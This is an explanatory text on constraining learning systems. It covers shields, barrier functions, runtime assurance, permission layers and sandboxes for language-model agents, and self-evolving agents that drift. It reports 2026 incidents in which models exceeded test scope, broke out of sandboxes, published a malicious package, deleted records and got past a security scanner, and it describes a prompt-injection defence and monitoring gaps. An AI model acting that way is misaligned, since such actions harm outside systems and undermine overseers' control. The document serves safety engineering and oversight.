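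### Shields

A shield blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield from the rule and a simplified model of the world, which they call an abstraction.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The learner's job is to save energy. Nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level, but the shield works without that information.

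The computation treats safety as a game in which the world may make any move that the abstraction allows. It starts with W, the set of all states that satisfy the rule, and removes every state in which each available action might lead outside W. This can leave other states without a safe action, so the computation repeats the step until nothing changes. From any state that remains, it is possible to stay safe forever. In state s, the shield permits

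{a : every state that could follow s and a is in W}

Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if water flows in at 2 litres a second and nobody draws any. From 93 litres, the tank would reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it would reach 100. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening above 93 litres, before anything has gone wrong. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because users could draw off 3 litres before the valve could open again.

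A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or correct the learner's choices after it makes them. A correcting shield also works on an agent that has already been trained. This kind of shield must stay in place during use, because the agent may keep choosing forbidden actions whose consequences it has never experienced.

If the abstraction is right, the shield keeps the tank within the rule, however badly the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the abstraction.

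Several ordinary faults would break the guarantee. If a plumber fitted a valve that let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. A level sensor stuck at 60 could also cause an overflow. The shield would also let the water get hot enough to scald, because no rule covers temperature. Once the tank does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the shield stops blocking anything. A developer would want a safe fallback at that point, such as an alarm and a manual shut-off.

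### Shields that allow some risk

A strict shield would keep the robot off a busy pavement, because almost any move there could lead to a collision if everyone else moved in the worst possible way. A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of staying safe for the next h steps is high enough, for example 95%. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% prevented nearly all the slips, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training.

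These shields require the probability of each state that can follow an action. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these probabilities during training and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. They assume the developer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is.

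Early estimates of an action's risk are imprecise. If the estimate ranges from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, which may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show it to be safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues exempt the 5% of moves that are random from the shield, so it makes exploration less dangerous but deliberately leaves some of the danger. When they confined those moves to permitted actions instead, the agent missed better routes in two of their five simulated environments.

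They ran each version 100 times. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it:

| Agent | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |

The agent lost about 22 points under the shield with learned probabilities. Just under half of that loss came from avoiding the well, since the agent lost 10.5 points even under a shield with perfect information. The rest came from having to learn the probabilities, and a developer could recover some of it with better data, without accepting more crashes.

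The number of steps the shield looks ahead also matters. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. Looking ahead 100 steps eliminated the unsafe episodes and cut the reward from 9.57 to 5.12.

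### Control barrier functions

These shields work with a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a method for such systems. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

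where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to approach.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a fence x metres away. Let h = x and α(h) = 0.5h. If the robot's speed towards the fence is v, then x shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5x, or

v ≤ 0.5x

The robot may travel at 2 m/s when it is 4 m from the fence and at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The permitted speed at the fence is zero. If the robot starts at 4 m and always drives as fast as the rule permits, its distance from the fence after t seconds is 4e^(−0.5t) metres. It is about 1.5 m away after two seconds and 3 cm away after ten, and it never reaches the fence. Earlier versions of the method did not let h decrease at all, which would have kept the robot from approaching the fence.

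The rule can filter any learned policy's commands by replacing a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. At 3 m the limit is 1.5 m/s, so a command to drive at 1 m/s passes unchanged and a command to drive at 2 m/s is reduced to 1.5 m/s.

If the designer has a suitable h, a model of how the robot responds to commands, and a reliable measurement of its position, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error pushes it out, the same condition brings it back. A robot 0.2 m over the line would have to retreat at 0.1 m/s or more. This recovery helps only if the designer has drawn the line some distance in front of the real fence.

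The fence example is too simple because it assumes an accurate sensor and a robot that can change speed instantly. If the sensor reads 1 m too far, the rule still permits 0.5 m/s when the robot touches the fence, so the designer should subtract the largest likely error from every reading. Following the rule from 4 m away also requires braking at 1 m/s². A heavily loaded robot that can brake at only 0.4 m/s² needs 5 m to stop from 2 m/s and will hit the fence. Its designer would have to choose an h that depends on speed as well as distance.

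Real controllers also act at intervals. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition for that case:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(x_t), with η between 0 and 1

If the robot updates its speed once a second, the original rule halves its distance to the fence each time, from 4 m to 2 m to 1 m, which satisfies the condition with η = 0.5. If the robot updated every three seconds, its first move at 2 m/s would carry it 6 m, through the fence.

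Finally, the function covers only the hazards somebody put into it. A child standing between the robot and the fence does not change x, so the filter would let the robot drive into her.

### Runtime assurance

Another approach, called runtime assurance, lets the learned controller run the system while it can do so safely and has a simple, verified controller take over when it can't. Amodei and colleagues described an early form in which a helicopter follows a fixed routine to gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground. They thought such routines worked well if only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. They also suggested a more general principle, under which the helicopter may dive as long as a trusted controller can still pull it out.

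*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) turns this principle into a switching rule. Before each step, a program forecasts what would happen if the learned controller acted once and a backup controller then took over. The program allows the learned controller's action only if it forecasts that the system will stay safe throughout and reach, within a fixed number of steps, a region where the backup can keep it indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup acts immediately.

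Someone must supply the backup controller and prove that it works in that region, but the learned controller can be any neural network and needs no proof. The forecasts come from a statistical model that learns how the system moves and estimates its own uncertainty. If the risk of a failed recovery is at most ε_t at step t, the total risk is at most the sum of the ε_t. For a simulated hopping robot, a risk of at most 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to at most 10%, so the method guaranteed at least a 90% probability of a safe run.

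Goodall and Belardinelli tested their method in ten simulated environments, with five runs in each. They compared it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit average cost and don't need a backup. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of safe runs at the end of training:

| Task | With backup | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 30.7 (100%) | 152 (98.0%) | 171 (81.1%) |
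| Drive a weak car up a mountain | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Steer around an awkward obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hop without falling | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The backup reduced reward in the pole task, where CPO earned five times as much and failed in 2% of runs. In the mountain task, the method with the backup was both the safest and the most rewarding. The hopping result overstates how well the method worked, because the backup intervened at every step and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright while the learned controller did nothing. The method also allowed some violations early in training, before the forecasts were accurate. For complex machines, finding a large region in which a simple controller is provably safe remains an open problem.

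A person can serve as the backup, but nobody can verify a person's attention in the same way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two self-driving vehicle accidents. In both, US investigators looked beyond the technical failures to the lack of adequate safety measures, and in one they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

### Whether safety has to cost reward

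*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that trains and works behind a perfect safety filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that always stays safe. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest region in which safety can be maintained. The proof assumes that the agent starts in that region, that the environment's rules don't change and that the learning method would converge without the filter.

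This is consistent with the losses near the gravity well because the two results use different comparisons. The agent with no shield earned 30.35 there by crashing in nearly every episode. The theorem guarantees only that the filter adds no loss beyond what safety requires, not that a filtered agent will match an unsafe one. An imperfect filter can add a large loss, as the shield with learned probabilities did.

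Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five runs of each. One filter forecast the car's path under a fallback controller and permitted an action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. It had no violations, even during training. The other used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It had some violations, though fewer than CPO or an ordinary learner. With either filter, the car's final reward was at least as high as with the two unfiltered methods. In one task the forecasting filter also sped up learning, probably because the car lost less time to crashes. On a real pavement, the forecasts would be less accurate and stopping would not always be safe.

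Bragg and Habli (2018) warn in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that excessive constraints may reduce overall safety. For example, a robot forbidden to exceed 4 km/h in the rain might be unable to get out of a cyclist's way. They would have developers show that both the fail-safe state and the switch into it are safe.

All methods that block actions rely on predicting what those actions will do. Bensalem and colleagues argue that shields therefore transfer poorly to agents built on language models, whose environments have no known model of how actions affect safety. This is too pessimistic for some actions. The shop's daily limit on refunds is an exact shield, because the payment system can predict the new total perfectly by addition. But the shop has no such way to calculate what a customer will do after reading an email.

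## Permissions and sandboxes for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents mostly limit what an agent can access, because the effects of a message are usually unpredictable. A permission boundary is the set of tools, data and credentials that software outside the model allows an agent to use. A sandbox is a computing environment that runs the agent with few or no outside connections.

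### One refund, layer by layer

Suppose the refund agent decides to refund a $45 kettle that arrived cracked. Its model produces a line of text naming the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The harness passes the line through a series of checks, any of which can block the refund.

| Layer | What happens to the kettle request | What this layer would refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool list | The refund tool is on the agent's list | A price change, because the agent has no tool for it |
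| Network | The sandbox lets the request out to the shop's gateway | A visit to a web link in the customer's message |
| Credentials | The gateway adds a key that works only for this customer's orders | A refund on somebody else's order |
| Spending limits | $45 is under the $50 cap, the order has had no refund, and today's total is under $2,000 | A refund of $51, or a second one for the kettle |
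| Rate limit | This is the third refund this hour, and the limit is five | The sixth refund in an hour |
| Human approval | The amount is above $30, so an employee looks at the order and approves | Anything above $30 that the employee rejects |

The gateway adds the key after the request has left the sandbox, so the model never sees it and no message can trick the agent into revealing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test the company's models to keep keys out of the agent's environment in the same way.

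The rate limit gives people time to react. If the agent can pay r refunds an hour, each of at most c dollars, and staff take t hours to notice a fault and stop it, the shop can lose at most r × c × t. With five refunds an hour, a $50 cap and a two-hour delay, the maximum loss is $500. At ten refunds a minute, the shop could lose up to $60,000 in the same two hours if it had no daily limit.

Human approval comes last because it takes the most staff time, and the employee should see only requests that have passed all the other checks. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, where the workflow always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where it pauses only if the agent requests help. The $30 rule is a checkpoint. Escalation is useful for odd cases that nobody could list beforehand, but it doesn't bound the agent, because it works only when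 the model detects that it needs help.

They also recommend staging writes, which means keeping each change as a draft or pending record before making it final. The shop could hold each refund for an hour before sending the money. This would make many mistakes reversible, though it would not prevent them.

### What a coded rule can support

A shop that says its agent never refunds more than $50 is making a claim about every message a customer could send. If the payment system enforces the limit, a programmer can verify the claim by reading the few lines that compare the amount with 50 and checking that the agent has no other way to pay out money. If the limit is only in the prompt, the shop has to rely on test results, and a customer who wants an undeserved refund will look for a message unlike those in the tests.

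A security test in July 2026 gives some idea of how badly an unenforced limit can fail. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave them live internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking. OpenAI, one of whose models took part, says the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of what appears to be the same evaluation. These models had instructions to attack something, so that rate can't be applied to a refund agent.

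Better prompts help some models. After several incidents in other security tests, Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the records and edited what they saw. When Claude Opus 4.7 saw clues that nobody had authorised its attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, according to The Decoder, the company thought a prompt with a clear scope might have prevented the incidents, which now looks too optimistic for at least one of the models.

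Anthropic now tells its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as factual claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The factual claim can be false, and a model that then reaches the real internet may treat it as a simulation.

Sophos, a security company, recommends fixed controls wherever possible, with prompts and the model's training as additional defences. For the shop, the prompt would cover things that no simple rule can check, such as asking for a photograph before believing that a kettle is cracked.

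### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Permission rules usually judge one action at a time, so they can miss harmful combinations of permitted actions. Suppose the refund agent may update a customer's bank details and refund up to $50 to the account on file. A thief who has got into a customer's account can ask the agent to change the bank details and then issue a refund, and both requests will pass every check in the table. Similarly, an agent that may read order histories and send email can leak those histories.

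The shop can forbid the combinations it thinks of, for instance by blocking refunds for a week after any change of bank details. To enforce this rule, the gateway needs a record of earlier actions, which it wouldn't need just to compare two numbers. The shop also can't anticipate every combination. An agent with 12 tools that takes ten steps can use them in 12^10 different sequences, or about 62 billion, before counting the different amounts and addresses it could enter.

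Another approach is to judge the session as a whole. OpenAI introduced what it calls trajectory-level monitoring after one of its models took a series of steps to get past a security scanner, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The monitor judges where the session is heading and can pause it. It can catch combinations of steps that nobody has listed, but this judgement is much harder than comparing an amount with a cap, and the monitor can be wrong.

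Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught three of its incidents. The newest ones, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. A classifier in the company's programming agent would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards rely partly on the models' own accounts, and they would have missed the most serious case because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

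*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks where each piece of data came from. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools and can only return values for the program to use, such as a date or an address. A separate interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

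Suppose someone asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to a colleague whose address is in a shared document. A command hidden in the document can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without reading the document. If an attacker has changed the address, the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and that its owner has no right to the minutes, so it stops or prompts the user.

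A shop would have to adapt this design, because its user may also be the attacker. It could treat its own returns procedure as the trusted request and everything the customer types as untrusted data. Like a refund cap, the design does nothing to stop false claims, which pass through it as ordinary values.

### What restrictions cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so its restrictions reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only what the policies express. The loss is probably larger for open-ended work, where an agent's next step depends on what it reads.

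Approval steps take staff time, and they become less useful when people tire of them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Its *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose the refund agent sends an employee 50 requests a day, two of which are bad. An employee who catches both approves 96%, and one who never looks approves 100%. The shop could tell the two apart by planting bad requests and counting how many get through. If the employee rejects all 60 planted requests, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5% by the rule of three.

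Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. It found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers were under pressure because new environments were arriving faster than the company could vet them.

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by switching them off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic found that new users of a programming agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in,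 which may be a sensible use of their attention. But watching works only for mistakes that a person can notice and reverse in time, so a business that drops approvals should keep its limits on the agent's spending.

### A narrow job or a general assistant

These drawbacks depend on how much an agent is meant to do. Safin and Balta place agents on two five-level scales, agency and autonomy. Agency, which corresponds roughly to the action space, ranges from a model that only reasons about text it receives to one that makes payments or changes official records. Autonomy ranges from an agent that carries out single commands to one that works alone while a person monitors it.

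Safin and Balta argue that an agent's power and its independence are linked. An agent that works alone gives people fewer chances to correct its errors, so it should have only the powers it can use reliably without help. By this reasoning, an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries can work alone because it can't change any record. A powerful tool that issues official notices can also be acceptable if an official triggers every step. An agent that is both powerful and independent would be the most valuable and the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta support the argument with worked examples from public administration and do not measure it, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of caps and error rates.

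The choice is harder when an agent will interact with other people's agents. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework sorts deployments by how much common governance the interacting agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. As a system moves from one organisation to the open internet, the organisation that deploys it holds fewer of the available controls.

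A shop's refund agent could go from working with the shop's own agents to dealing with unknown ones without any decision by the shop. If it passes damaged-goods reports to the shop's stock agent, the shop controls both and can change either. If a delivery company's agent helps determine who broke a kettle, the two companies need an agreement about credentials, records and who pays. Once customers send their own assistants to ask for refunds, the shop is dealing with agents it knows nothing about. An assistant can keep rewording and resubmitting the same claim long after a person would give up, so the shop's estimates based on human customers no longer apply.

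Reid and colleagues consider two settings for open environments. One locks down the agent's operating scope, and the other has general-purpose agents take part in polycentric governance, where rules emerge from many separate bodies with no central authority. The shop should choose the locked-down version. It loses little by doing so, because it wants an agent that settles returns, and its caps work the same way whether a person or a program makes the request.

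People buy a general assistant for its breadth, so its maker can't easily list the permitted tasks and test each one. The maker can still stage payments, cap the assistant's daily spending and track where data came from, but without those tests has to make weaker claims about safety. For example, the maker can say that the assistant will never spend more than $100 a day without approval, but not that it will spend the money well.

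### When agents reached real systems during testing and training

In 2026, several of the most carefully watched agents affected outside systems while their developers or government testers were still studying them.

| Setting | State of internet access | What the models affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's security tests, in a partner's environment | Open by mistake | A public software repository, a security vendor's database, a company's user records and other outside systems |
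| The UK AI Security Institute's security test, July | Open on purpose | Real people and organisations |
| An OpenAI test, July | Closed, but the models broke out | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services |
| OpenAI's training, 20 September | Open by mistake | Outside services |

Fortune (2026) reported the number of services in the OpenAI test, but OpenAI has named only Hugging Face. Anthropic's tests caused real damage. In one incident, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published. In another, Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

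Anthropic was slow to detect its four incidents, in which each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. It searched roughly 141,000 test records, found three incidents and published them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January, in a set of records the first search had missed. The UK institute was much faster. Its test began on 25 July, and it told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August.

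Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models reasoned with a bias towards that belief, despite plenty of evidence against it, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they did. When it simulated the worst case again, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, which is still a failure rate few people would rely on. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

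Milder cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and reaching data that the site's owner had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local governments in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and said the effects were minimal. Some of these cases occurred during the company's own everyday use of Claude, so the unusual conditions of hacking exercises can't explain all of them.

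Both companies stopped some work to change their practices. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. In October it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

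OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July incident. The September incident led to another pause, and training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On 23 October the company announced that it had ended live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. These models now use a stored version of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). Some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, so the isolation is incomplete.

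Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said earlier in October that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect require moving research teams into them, and he was unsure that the safety benefit would justify the cost to a company acting alone (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*). OpenAI's stored web is a cheaper compromise because it isolates the models in training and leaves the staff where they are.

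### Evidence that a bound holds

In Anthropic's tests, the prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access, and the company had no adequate process for discovering the error. It admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A developer needs evidence that a restriction works, just as it needs evidence for claims about the model.

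The evidence required depends on how the bound could fail. A tester can catch a mistaken setting by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run, and starting the run only if the attempt fails. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A check like this takes almost no effort and would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. It would not have helped in OpenAI's July test, where the environment was closed and the models used a flaw that nobody knew about.

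Finding a sandbox's unknown flaws requires attacking it. OpenAI had its most powerful models try to break out of its new training environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process. The models found real weaknesses, and the company sent fixes to several widely used open-source projects. Kitson reports that OpenAI's monitors currently catch every attempt, but that the company accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. Evidence that a sandbox is secure therefore goes out of date when a more capable model is placed in it, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. A $50 spending cap stays reliable for much longer because greater capability doesn't help an agent get a $51 payment past the limit, though the agent might find another route to the money.

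Checking an agent's records afterwards is a poor substitute for restricting it beforehand, particularly if the check covers only a sample. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of its evaluation records. Its first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, and a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 64% chance, (131/141)^6, of missing all six. Its later search of 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity, which is much stronger evidence, but that search came months after any harm the runs had done.

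Coverage is another weak point, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had good monitors where they expected trouble but left gaps elsewhere. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that before the July incident, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use of its frontier models and its largest training runs, and did not cover every training job that used tools. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security, but says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

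OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make equally rigorous arguments for AI. Even a rough version would require developers to state, for example, that the sandbox has no internet access and explain how they know.

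The incidents also show that setting bounds on the day of release, as is usual, is too late for some agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Testers often switch off the remaining safeguards to find out what a model can do. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that a model is tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A model under test may therefore be less restrained than the version customers get, and its developer knows less about it. Test environments should be more tightly closed than customers' environments, but in 2026 they were sometimes more open.

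Developers also need to be able to stop a run quickly. OpenAI's research systems now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and stop work automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A 35-second halt is fast enough to interrupt a run of 10 or 34 hours, provided that a person or monitor raises the alarm early.

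If the test version of a shop's refund agent holds a working key to the payment system, its practice refunds will pay out real money. Before the first test, a programmer should use the agent's own account to attempt a live payment and confirm that the system refuses it. Before launch, the programmer should also try a refund of $51, a second refund on the same order and a connection to an outside website. These checks take an afternoon, and the shop should repeat them whenever anyone changes the gateway or gives the agent a new tool.

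## Limiting what a system may learn after release

Test evidence goes out of date when the system changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes this problem in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on the change. Nearly all of it applies after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the refund agent's greeting. Retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, and in the worst case the shop has to start collecting evidence again. Suppose the agent updates itself every night and handles 200 conversations a day. If no evidence carries over, each version gets only 200 trials, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its failure rate never falls below 1.5%, even after years without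 a mistake.

Showing that an update improves an agent's performance does not fill this gap. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety. For example, an agent may have learned to close complaints faster by refunding every customer.

### Updated weights

Shao and colleagues call harmful drift in self-improving agents "misevolution", and they measured it separately for weights, memory, tools and workflow. In their simulation, a service agent collapsed after one well-rated refund.

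To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. Every model trained on its own data gave fewer safe responses afterwards on standard tests of harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and checked safety every ten, they saw a gradual decline, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Subsequent safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own data.

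Another agent avoided phishing sites before it was trained to use a computer by practising on its own failures, but clicked on them afterwards. Most of these models were small, so the size of the decline is a poor guide to how much the leading models of 2026 would decline. Regular tests may at least catch a decline that is gradual.

### Stored memory

A system with fixed weights can still learn through memory, and this can do as much damage as updating the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through real programming problems for three rounds and store the strategies it found. The share of harmful-code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the memories as reference raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

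Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to make agents carry out more harmful tasks. They let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks and counted how many they carried out. The count rose for every model on all three sets of tests.

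A longer prompt can also make a model behave worse, so the researchers ran a control in which extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that five of the agents carried out:

| Model | Before collecting memories | With memories | With extra instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
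| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The control rules out length as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to stored experience that records how to finish tasks but rarely when to decline them, which makes the agent more likely to act. Retrieving more memories at a time made the effect stronger. When the memory also held refusals, the agents behaved more safely but began to turn down harmless requests. A refund agent whose memory consists of settled claims would likewise have few examples of justified refusals.

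### Self-written tools and workflows

Some agents save programs or written procedures and reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. In the second, a carelessly written tool could do damage. For example, the archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when the agent writes it would therefore miss nearly half of these failures.

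Agents were worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time. When explicitly instructed to assess safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's saved procedures, which they call skills, affect its later work. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save the script as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent sends that person's settings out as well. Without the saved skill, the same request is safe.

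Researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills. Each run alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones. The researchers then erased everything except the skills and set three more harmless tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. The result shows that harm can easily outlast the conversation that caused it. An ordinary business should expect a lower rate, because an attacker wrote half of the tasks the agents learned from, far more than most businesses would face. Every agent also ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

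*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the growth of an agent's tool library an irreversible ratchet, because a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in every later generation. "Irreversible" is too strong, since an operator can delete a tool, but someone must first identify which one to delete. That can be hard because tools that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination.

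A workflow can be unsafe even when nothing in it looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for the best way to organise a coding agent's work. The resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most harmful.

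### Feedback from people and data the system has changed

A system can also learn from data that it has distorted. Suppose the shop's software checks 100 refund claims a day for fraud, all from whichever of two districts has more recorded cases. In both districts, 2% of claims are false. By chance, the records start with three cases in the north and two in the south. The software therefore checks only northern claims and finds about two false ones a day. After 30 days, the records contain about 63 cases from the north and two from the south, so the north looks about thirty times as dishonest.

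More data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. If the shop also checked ten random claims a day in each district, and learned only from the share of those random claims that were false, it would find that about 2% were false in both districts.

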